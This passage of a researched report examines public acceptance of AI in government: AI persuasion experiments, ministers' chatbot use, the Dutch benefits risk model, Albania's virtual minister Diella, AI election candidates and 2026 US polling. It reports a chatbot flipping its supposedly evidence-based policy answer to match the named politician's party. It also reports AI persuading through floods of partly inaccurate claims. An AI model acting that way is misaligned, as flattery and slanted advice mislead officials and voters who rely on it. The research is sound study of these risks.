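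The Swiss and American findings can both be right. People who use AI often may come to like it more, while others mostly hear about its mistakes and the jobs it threatens. This also wasn't a fair test of the competence argument, because a chatbot's ability to write good letters doesn't show that it can allocate a budget. Still, progress in AI does not automatically make people more willing to let it decide, and may make them less willing for a time.

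Acceptance also depends on what people compare AI with. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making makes the use of AI seem less problematic* describes an experiment in which Florian Stoeckel and colleagues varied the order of questions. People evaluated AI decisions more favourably when they had first considered how biased human decision-makers might be. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who had just thought about AI decisions judged human ones more harshly.

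This gives some support to the argument that people tired of politicians would turn to machines. If news of corruption works like a question about bias, support for AI decisions could jump after a scandal. But the questionnaire had just prompted the comparison that produced the effect, and bias is not the same as corruption. In Britain and Japan, people who distrusted the government were no keener than others on AI that decides for politicians. A scandal might help an AI candidate most if the vote came soon afterwards.

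### Persuasion by AI

AI could also argue people out of their resistance to AI decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

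AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat did, and every group of humans did worse:

| Human persuaders | Points gained | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

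The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and had a reason to try hard, with prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved after coaching, but by so little that it could have been chance.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from around 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

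People were bad at noticing the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Prior knowledge of the issue protected people only slightly. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. This matters for the attention argument, which relies on informed citizens to judge claims about AI well. A citizen who asked an AI system about a proposal to let AI write the city budget could receive dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour and would need far longer to check them.

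In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the comparison group, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. So AI can affect people's actions as well as their answers, at least when the action costs them £1 or less.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. After five to ten months, AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

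This decay makes some political decisions more vulnerable to persuasion than others. If a council renews its AI contract every year, residents who were talked into supporting it have time to change their minds before the next renewal. But the result of a single referendum on an AI system that nobody could later remove would depend on what they thought that week. The effect of warnings about AI could fade too, since Wuttke and colleagues measured people's reactions immediately after each text, before they had time to wear off.

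Attentive citizens might also talk to AI about politics every week, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. But they would often be asking for information from a system that hadn't been told to persuade them. The AI in the experiments had instructions to win the argument, and it spoke to paid participants who had agreed to a conversation. Many people would ignore a political message from a stranger, and a friend or a trusted local councillor might argue better than an unfamiliar canvasser.

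Both sides of a dispute could use AI, so its advantage needn't favour machine rule. Opponents of an AI-written budget could ask a model to find the weaknesses in it and explain them to residents. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Those companies would have an interest in the result of a dispute about how much power AI should have.

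### A system that really governed better

No participant in these experiments faced an AI system that they knew governed better than people. Starke and Lünich described a hypothetical algorithm, and the texts by Wuttke and colleagues described promised benefits. The results therefore apply best to the first time a government proposes to let AI decide something important, when voters would know just as little about how well it works.

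A long record of success would probably remove some objections to AI rule but leave others. In the EU experiment, the algorithm scored 0.22 points lower than politicians on achieving goals and 0.49 points lower on giving citizens a say. Good results could close the first gap and leave the second unchanged. People might still accept AI rule, though. The EU's politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on giving citizens a say, and most Europeans tolerate their decisions.

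Participants also lost nothing by refusing the AI. If a neighbouring city had let an AI system run its hospitals for ten years and had much shorter waiting lists, refusing would mean waiting longer for an operation. In that situation, some people who rejected the algorithm in an online survey would surely accept it. Others might become more opposed after meeting someone the system had treated badly who couldn't find anyone to complain to.

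The objection to dependency is the most likely to persist as AI improves, because people raised it even against AI that offered benefits. But those benefits were faster, more efficient administration, and people might accept dependence in return for something much more valuable.

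## Cases where AI has sought or been given a political role

Politicians have already given AI a part in politics, even though no AI system yet governs better than people. Since 2017 people have tried to enter AI systems in elections, a prime minister has called one a minister, and officials have begun asking chatbots for advice. Most of the systems that made headlines had a smaller role than their promoters claimed, though a little-known Dutch system had a larger one than it seemed to.

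### Advice to ministers and officials

In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often asked ChatGPT and Le Chat, a French chatbot, for a second opinion, asking, for example, what others had done or whether he should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, objected that people had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister didn't give the chatbots sensitive information. That addressed secrecy but not Dignum's concern about influence. Nothing suggests that a chatbot settled any of Kristersson's decisions, and because he spoke openly about the habit, voters could hold it against him.

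Finding out what ministers ask chatbots is usually harder. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* looks at Germany, Switzerland and Britain. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with chatbots, mainly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer, and repeats this four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he wrote as minister under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that capacity at all, which fits his account only if none of this use was part of his work as minister.

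New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They included which podcasts to appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then rejected broader requests for such records as "vexatious". Citizens can infer little about what other ministers ask from these seven harmless questions, and they have no regular way of learning more.

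Chatbots have become ordinary office tools for officials below ministers. The British government built a chatbot called Redbox for its own staff, and in summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. The government could still stop using a particular chatbot quite easily, but it replaced Redbox with others, and nobody needed to decide whether officials should keep using chatbots.

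AlgorithmWatch is concerned that a chatbot can change an official's view of the evidence without the official noticing, though it does not claim that officials have handed over their decisions. To test this, it wrote prompts that officials might use and varied the details. One prompt asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and mentioned that the answer was for a particular politician. When AlgorithmWatch replaced a politician from the centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU, the chatbot's answer reversed, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer.

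This was a small test with invented prompts, and similar changes often made no difference. Still, it shows how a minister could make worse decisions while still making all of them herself. If the chatbot presents her own opinion back to her as a finding, she loses an adviser who might have told her she was wrong. If several of her officials ask the same chatbot similar questions, she may also mistake their matching answers for independent agreement.

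The most dramatic example, and probably the least certain, is the set of tariffs that the Trump administration announced on most of the world in April 2025, using a formula that may have come from a chatbot. Observers worked out that the rate for many countries was the US trade deficit in goods with that country, divided by US imports from it, and then halved. A deficit of $60 billion on imports of $100 billion would give a tariff of 30%. Several chatbots suggested much the same formula when people asked them how to correct trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the connection "admittedly unprovable", and a hurried official could have thought of such simple arithmetic without a chatbot. Even if a chatbot did supply the formula, President Trump chose to impose the tariffs, though the formula mattered more than that choice to a country facing a rate of 46% instead of 10%.

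Governments have also announced AI advisers. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* describes Ion, which Romania presented in March 2023 as the world's first AI councillor. Ion was supposed to summarise what Romanians wanted. The prime minister demonstrated it in a live conversation that later turned out to be staged, and by early 2025 its website had stopped responding. There is no sign that it influenced any decision.

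In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as a non-voting advisory member from January 2026. Emirati citizens do not elect the cabinet, so any power the system gained would come from ministers rather than from voters.

### Advice to voters

Voters also consult chatbots. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 people about the week before the British general election of July 2024. About 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote, which would be roughly six million people. In the researchers' experiments, talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

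Some of those six million people may have wanted only information they could also get from a newspaper, such as what each party plans to do about rents. But some voters do want to be told whom to vote for, and before the Dutch election of October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to rely on chatbots for that advice. The habit may become more common as today's young adults grow older. The Reuters Institute found in 2025 that 7% of people across dozens of countries used chatbots for news each week, compared with 15% of those under 25.

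Voters make the decision in all these cases, so chatbots would change an election mainly by giving many voters the same slanted answer, as the models tested in Japan might have done. If chatbots had led one in fifty of the six million British users to switch to the same party, 120,000 votes would have moved. That is an average of fewer than 200 in each of the 650 constituencies, enough to change the result only in the closest ones. If half the electorate used chatbots and one in ten of those users switched, about twenty times as many votes would move, which could decide who governed.

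### Drafting laws

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office that would use AI to write laws. The AI would also suggest amendments to existing laws, based on data from courts and ministries about how those laws work in practice. Officials expected AI to make lawmaking up to 70% faster.

The increase in speed could itself weaken human control. If legislators have time to read ten bills a month carefully and an AI system lets ministers send them thirty, they must either delay twenty or approve them with little scrutiny. In a democracy, losing that scrutiny would remove one of the main checks on the drafter. It matters less in the Emirates, where the Federal National Council mostly advises and the rulers appoint half of its members.

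Germany has tried AI drafting on a much smaller scale. According to AlgorithmWatch, Chancellor Friedrich Merz described testing a tool on his government's "active pension", a tax break for people who work past retirement age. He found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". Elected people still made the main decisions, because the coalition had already decided on the policy and the Bundestag still had to pass it. But whether self-employed pensioners qualify for a tax break, for instance, can depend on a single phrase, and a minister who cares only about the general policy may leave that phrase as the tool wrote it.

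### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch benefits scandal is the clearest case here of software affecting binding decisions that officials could not properly check. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim money towards childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance. From 2013 a risk model helped the authority to choose which claims to investigate. The process went roughly like this:

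1. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. It treated not having Dutch nationality as one sign of higher risk.
2. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores by hand, and the authority could stop payments in the meantime. Amnesty International later found that the officials had no information about why a score was high.
3. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their own full share of the childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A small mistake could cost a family tens of thousands of euros.
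4. Officials refused repayment plans to many parents whom they accused of deliberate or serious wrongdoing.

So in practice the model determined which families officials looked at. On the ladder of roles it was a decider with a human override, since an official could always conclude that a flagged family had done nothing wrong. But officials had no explanation of the flag to assess, and they worked in an organisation that was looking for fraud.

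The demand for full repayment came not from the software but from a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Human teams also investigated everyone who used certain childminding agencies, without needing the risk model to identify them. Many families would still have received ruinous demands without the software. The scandal therefore involved only a partial transfer of control to software, and that transfer did so much damage because the human decisions that followed were so harsh.

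The scandal also shows how hard it can be to find out who made a decision. A minister could blame the tax authority, an official could blame the score, and a judge could blame the law. Persistent parents and their lawyers, journalists at RTL Nieuws and Trouw, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, eventually worked out what had happened. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had done the parents unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on January 15, 2021.

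The resignation did Rutte little political harm. An election was due in March anyway, his party again won the most seats, and he led the next government too. Voters could have removed him, but they were voting during a pandemic, and most had never received a demand from the tax authority. This counts against the idea that a scandal about automated decisions will decide an election, even when it brings down a government. The state did admit the wrong and begin compensating families.

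### Albania's virtual minister

Albania promised a much more powerful AI system than the Dutch one. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a virtual minister called Diella and put it in charge of public procurement. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes him as saying that decisions on tenders for government contracts would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella", which would make them "100% incorruptible".

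Rama defended Diella with the argument for a disinterested ruler. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, and that Albania is a country of cousins, where it isn't easy to be completely fair.

But Diella received no legal powers. It had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. When President Bajram Begaj approved the new cabinet on September 15, Diella was not among its 16 members, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so Rama could not legally have appointed it as one. A month later, Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist,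 told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot".

The avatar's lack of power did not make people less angry. On September 18 Rama played parliament a video in which the avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, claimed to be "constitutional" though not human. Opposition members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out, and the debate ended after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought this suited Rama, because the opposition had spent its time on an avatar instead of the government's programme and the disputed election in May. If Fuga is right, a conspicuous AI appointment can divert the public attention that was supposed to protect democracy.

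Kayser-Bril worries that corruption could be harder to detect if Diella ever did choose the winners of tenders. Officials who take bribes now risk leaving evidence. If nobody could examine the software, the people who controlled it could alter its code or training data to favour a particular company, and their choice would look like an impartial calculation by an incorruptible machine.

A later investigation gave this worry more weight. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and the agency's director and deputy director face charges, though as of August 2026 prosecutors had indicted nobody. The contracts for Diella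 were not among the suspect tenders. But even an AI that took no bribes would depend on the people who built it, and the government chose an agency whose officials are now accused of the kind of corruption Diella was meant to prevent.

Two parties have gone to court to stop Diella. One is Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses. She had agreed to appear as the assistant on e-Albania but not as a minister, and she sued for €1 million. An administrative court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead, Ta Nea reported in March 2026.

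In the other case, 39 members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister. The court rejected their request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that the judges found that the decrees addressed one person, Rama, and set no general rule that the court could review. The judges also found that the members had not shown that anyone had taken one of their powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për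 ministren virtuale* (2026).

The court's remarks on AI in general may matter more than the result. It described Diella as a data-processing platform that has no legal personality and cannot act independently. It said a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials, who remain responsible for whatever they do with it. It also said institutions must keep the system under human supervision and be able to suspend it if someone might have manipulated it. One judge agreed with rejecting the request but thought the majority had gone further than the case required.

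The court's ruling comes close to a constitutional ban on formal transfer by decree, and it includes two of the means that separate delegation from abdication, checking and suspending the software. But it can't ensure that officials use them. If an official had to approve 200 rankings of bids a week, she would be responsible for all of them but could examine only a few, and the software would decide the rest. Albanians would then know which official to blame for a decision, but not whether she or the software had made it.

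By late 2026 Diella had not reached even that stage, as far as anyone outside the government could tell. In August the government had still not fully explained how she would oversee tenders. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that in September Rama defended her at the United Nations General Assembly as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, a more modest aim than taking tender decisions away from ministries. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covered a November video in which she still appeared as a minister, announcing a reform of centralised purchasing that Rama and his officials had made.

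### Candidates for election

People have also put AI systems forward as candidates, asking voters to give them power over a much wider range of decisions than Rama promised Diella. Several never reached a ballot. Evgeny Rodionov, a YouTuber, organised a petition in 2017 to enter Alisa, a virtual assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, in the 2018 presidential election, but Kayser-Bril found no sign that he tried to submit the candidacy. Researchers in New Zealand presented a chatbot called SAM as a future representative, but its social media posts stopped in March 2018, two years before the next general election. In Denmark, an artists' collective founded the Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead and a programme drawn from the writings of fringe parties. The party fell far short of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to stand.

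Others did reach the ballot, always through a human who could legally hold the office. Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, in 2018. His posters showed a robot, and he promised that AI would analyse the city's data and make its policies fairer. The lawyer Andrew Gray ran in a British by-election in 2023 and promised to take his positions from Polis, the software that looks for common ground in what people write. In 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton as AI Steve, an avatar that residents could talk to at any hour, and said he would vote as they wanted. The same year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to leave the decisions to VIC, a chatbot he had built with OpenAI's technology.

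| Candidate | Election | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda, "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, 2018 | 4,013 | 9.3% |
| Andrew Gray | Selby and Ainsty by-election, 2023 | 99 | 0.3% |
| Steve Endacott, AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 | 0.3% |
| Victor Miller, VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, primary, 2024 | 327 | 2.8% |

Matsuda stood again in 2022 and lost again. If any of these candidates had won, the human would have held the office and could have ignored the AI. Voters would have had only his word that he wouldn't. Miller also depended on OpenAI, a company that nobody in Cheyenne had elected. It cut off his chatbot during the campaign because its rules forbade that use. If that had happened after he took office, he would have had trouble keeping his promise to leave every decision to VIC.

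These results are weak evidence that voters have considered rule by AI and rejected it. None of the candidates had the backing of a major party or a realistic chance of winning. In Britain, only the candidate with the most votes wins a seat, so even someone who liked the idea of AI Steve had a good reason to vote for a party that could win. Independents with no following often get less than 1% of the vote, whatever they propose. The AI systems were also much weaker than today's, let alone ones that surpass humans, so a voter could reject VIC and still support a more capable system.

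The higher figures are just as hard to interpret. Matsuda won over 9% of the vote, but he was one of only two candidates running against the mayor, who took about 80%. Some of Matsuda's supporters may have cared little about AI and just wanted to vote against the mayor.

Surveys and election results each settle little on their own. In 2021, 31% of British respondents supported giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. Three years later, AI Steve got 0.3% of the vote in Brighton. Voting for AI Steve meant giving up the chance to support another candidate, whereas survey respondents lost nothing by approving of the idea. A fairer test would be for a large party to make the same promise in some constituencies but not in others, though no party has much reason to try this.

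In September 2025 the Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that had won no seats, announced that an AI would become its leader after its founder resigned. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, became its nominal head. The AI was to decide matters such as dividing the party's resources, but would not tell members what political positions to take. This gave the AI real authority, but only over people who had chosen to join the party and could leave it.

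### Transfers by vote and by habit

No vote by citizens or their representatives gave an AI system binding power over public decisions in any of these cases. None of the five attempts on the ballot won. Albania's president named a virtual minister in a decree, but the Constitutional Court held that the virtual minister had received no power. The United Arab Emirates gave AI a non-voting cabinet seat.

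People have handed more to AI by habit than by vote, though it is hard to say how much of this was power. Ministers in at least two countries regularly think through problems with chatbots, thousands of civil servants have them at work, and millions of voters have consulted them. Most of this is advice that people remain free to ignore. Only the Dutch risk model clearly determined an outcome that officials then lacked the information to check, and a harsh law was also partly responsible for that outcome. There have therefore been no clear transfers of power by vote, one partial transfer by habit, and many cases in which nobody outside the office could tell whether power had shifted.

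This count probably understates the transfers by habit. Candidates and prime ministers publicise their AI systems to get attention, but ministers' conversations with chatbots came to light through a chance remark in an interview or a freedom of information request. Its victims worked for years to expose the Dutch model. The count may also overstate voters' opposition to a formal transfer, because no serious contender has yet proposed one.

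Britain's 2024 election gives a rough sense of how many more people consult AI about politics than vote to give it a role in government. About six million people used chatbots to inform their vote in the week before the election, while 179 voted for the candidate who said he would let one help him govern. Reactions to AI in government have also been uneven. Diella, which had no power, caused an uproar in parliament within a week of its announcement, whereas the Dutch risk model had been in use for about seven years when the government fell.

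## Whether public attention to AI has risen as systems improved

According to the attention argument, people will watch AI more closely as it becomes more capable. AI has improved a great deal since 2022, so this prediction can be tested. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters often ask about AI and voters elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026.

People can worry about AI (concern) without letting it affect their vote (salience), learning more about it (knowledge) or doing anything about it (action). Americans' concern rose sharply in 2023 and has changed much less since. Salience and action rose later, mostly in 2026, and were mainly about data centers rather than what AI should be allowed to decide.

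### Concern

Most Americans are worried about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the NORC research centre from September 24 to 28, 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In early October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for foreign competition and 60% for illegal immigration.

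Poll questions asked more than once are better for seeing whether worry has grown. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether AI products make them nervous. Fox News and Reuters have also repeated some of their questions.

| Statement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
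| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, US) | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in August 2023, 50% in June 2025 |
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, about 30 countries) | 39% in 2022 | 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 |
| AI will change how we live "a lot" (Fox News, US) | 43% in 2023 | 53% in early 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future (Reuters, US) | about 62% in August 2025 | 62% in October 2026 |
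| The government should not use AI to pick military targets (Reuters, US) | 49% in August 2025 | 57% in October 2026 |

In the Pew and Ipsos series, concern rose by more than ten points around the time ChatGPT became famous, then levelled off even though AI kept improving. People seem to have reacted more to discovering what AI could do than to each later advance. The Ipsos figures suggest that this also happened outside the United States.

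The flat 62% is more surprising, because over roughly the same period AI systems nearly caught up with professional forecasters and there were reports of AI agents hacking into corporate networks. People may still have noticed these developments. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI might get out of control, and in 2026 that it probably would, could have agreed both times. Some people may also have become more worried because of the hacking reports while others became less worried from using AI every day, and these changes would cancel out. The polls could also have missed a rise of two or three points, given their margins of error.

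The figure is evidence against the idea that better AI, or even alarming incidents, will steadily make more people worried. It doesn't show whether people who were already worried now care more.

Opposition to letting AI pick military targets rose by eight points, so people did change their minds about one specific use. The war with Iran may explain part of this. Most voters thought the decision to take military action was wrong, according to exit polls in CBS News (2026), and opposition to the war may have turned some of them against military AI.

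Other polls from 2026 suggest that concern rose but don't establish it. In an NBC poll that Newsmax reported in March, 57% of registered voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But the questions differed, and midterm voters are not a representative sample of registered voters.

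### Salience

Very few voters put AI first when they have to choose a single issue. In October 2026, 3% told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country. After the election, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest share of any option he offered (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The exit polls seem to contradict this. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters told NBC that data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so their figures may not be independent.

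The answers are compatible because voters could call many issues major factors but choose only one as the most important. A voter who thinks data centres are raising her electricity bill, for example, might choose the cost of living as her top issue and still call data centres a major factor. So AI mattered somewhat to a great many voters but decided very few votes.

One reason may be that most people don't yet feel AI has hurt them. In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation, but only 30% said it hurt their own lives, and 43% said it made no difference. Voters also didn't clearly prefer either party on AI. In a March NBC poll, 20% said Republicans were better at handling it and 19% said Democrats were.

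Public attention has probably still risen. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that the 3% who named data centres are a small minority, but argues that nobody would have named them in 2024. That claim is a guess rather than a poll result. Politicians' behaviour is better evidence, because they have a lot to lose by misjudging voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres.

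Texas governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wanted a moratorium on building data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all campaigned with hard-line positions on data centres.

It's hard to say how many votes this won the Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives by 48% to 25%. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But voters were also angry about prices and President Trump, and CBS News describes the election mainly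 as a referendum on him. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. That could be because many Republicans had also turned against data centres by then, so the candidates differed little on the issue.

### Campaign money

Two groups of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, made AI regulation their main cause. Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wants stricter rules. It spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future wants lighter federal rules, and its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit.

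Those totals are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Competitive races are better evidence. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, and the side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs supported had lost nine of them. That count combines two industries, and most of the losers were probably Republicans in a bad year for Republicans.

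The most striking defeat was that of Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Groups linked to Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million supporting her, which Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes as the largest bet by AI super PACs in the general election. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, note that both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. Voters therefore rarely had a direct choice between a candidate for AI regulation and one against it.

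Money didn't always buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors oppose. This gives some support to the premise that politicians compete for attentive voters, and more than the evidence from 2024 did, when parties mostly avoided AI.

### Knowledge

There is much less evidence that people know more about AI than they used to. In a late 2024 survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of respondents could pick the correct description of how chatbots work. More people have gained experience with AI since then, and 56% of American voters told NBC in March 2026 that they had used it in the previous two months. But someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works or who else is using one.

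People's confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge. In the Fox News poll from early 2026, 60% were confident they could tell whether something was AI-generated, the same share as in June 2025. AI-generated images and videos became more convincing between the two polls, so people who were testing their ability should have become less confident.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) offer some support for the attention argument. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents in all seven countries strongly agreed that AI requires regulation, and people who knew more about AI agreed more strongly. When choosing between two hypothetical regulations, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first,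 although in China the difference was too small to rule out chance.

However, people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. These are the people most likely to run ministries and companies. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether knowledge or support for regulation has grown. And a person can want strict rules for AI companies and still be happy to let a well-regulated AI system write her city's budget.

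It is even harder to establish what people know about existing AI law, because pollsters usually ask whether people want more regulation, not whether they know what current rules require. In October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans told Reuters they wanted stricter regulation. A politician could satisfy these people with a voluntary promise if they can't tell it from a binding law.

### From public pressure to law

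People acted most clearly in local votes on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local measures on November 3, 40 of which went against the developers. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 that would have made building easier. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for large developments.

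Far more people voted than the 3% who signed a petition about AI in 2024, but voting also took less effort. Someone who has already gone to vote for a governor only has to mark one more box. A vote in a small town is also much more likely to affect the result than one in a national election, and the voter can see the site of the proposed building from the road.

Residents of Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, proposed and passed such a measure themselves. Barry Blankenship started a group there after companies proposed two data centres near his home. Lawyers and volunteers from a statewide coalition helped communities like his draft ballot language. In November, 80% of Trenton's voters backed a city charter amendment prohibiting data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

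But National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that many of these laws cover only projects above a certain size or last only for a limited period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects already approved. WVXU expects most projects that already have permits to go ahead.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it creates a state office to oversee them. That office could keep working after the public loses interest, as Downs's critics would expect.

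The public's part in the RAISE Act is harder to establish. Its author, the state legislator Alex Bores, told Transformer that his proposals reflected what the vast majority of Americans already wanted. He was running for Congress at the time, and even if his proposals matched the polls, the polls may not have persuaded the governor. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that the text became much weaker just before she signed it, apparently at the request of technology investors. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million. Public opinion may have helped the bill survive, but it didn't prevent these changes.

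Bores then lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against big technology companies. The winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado. Transformer's earlier prediction that a defeat for Bores would make other Democrats more afraid of regulating AI therefore looks wrong so far.

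### From public pressure to a promise

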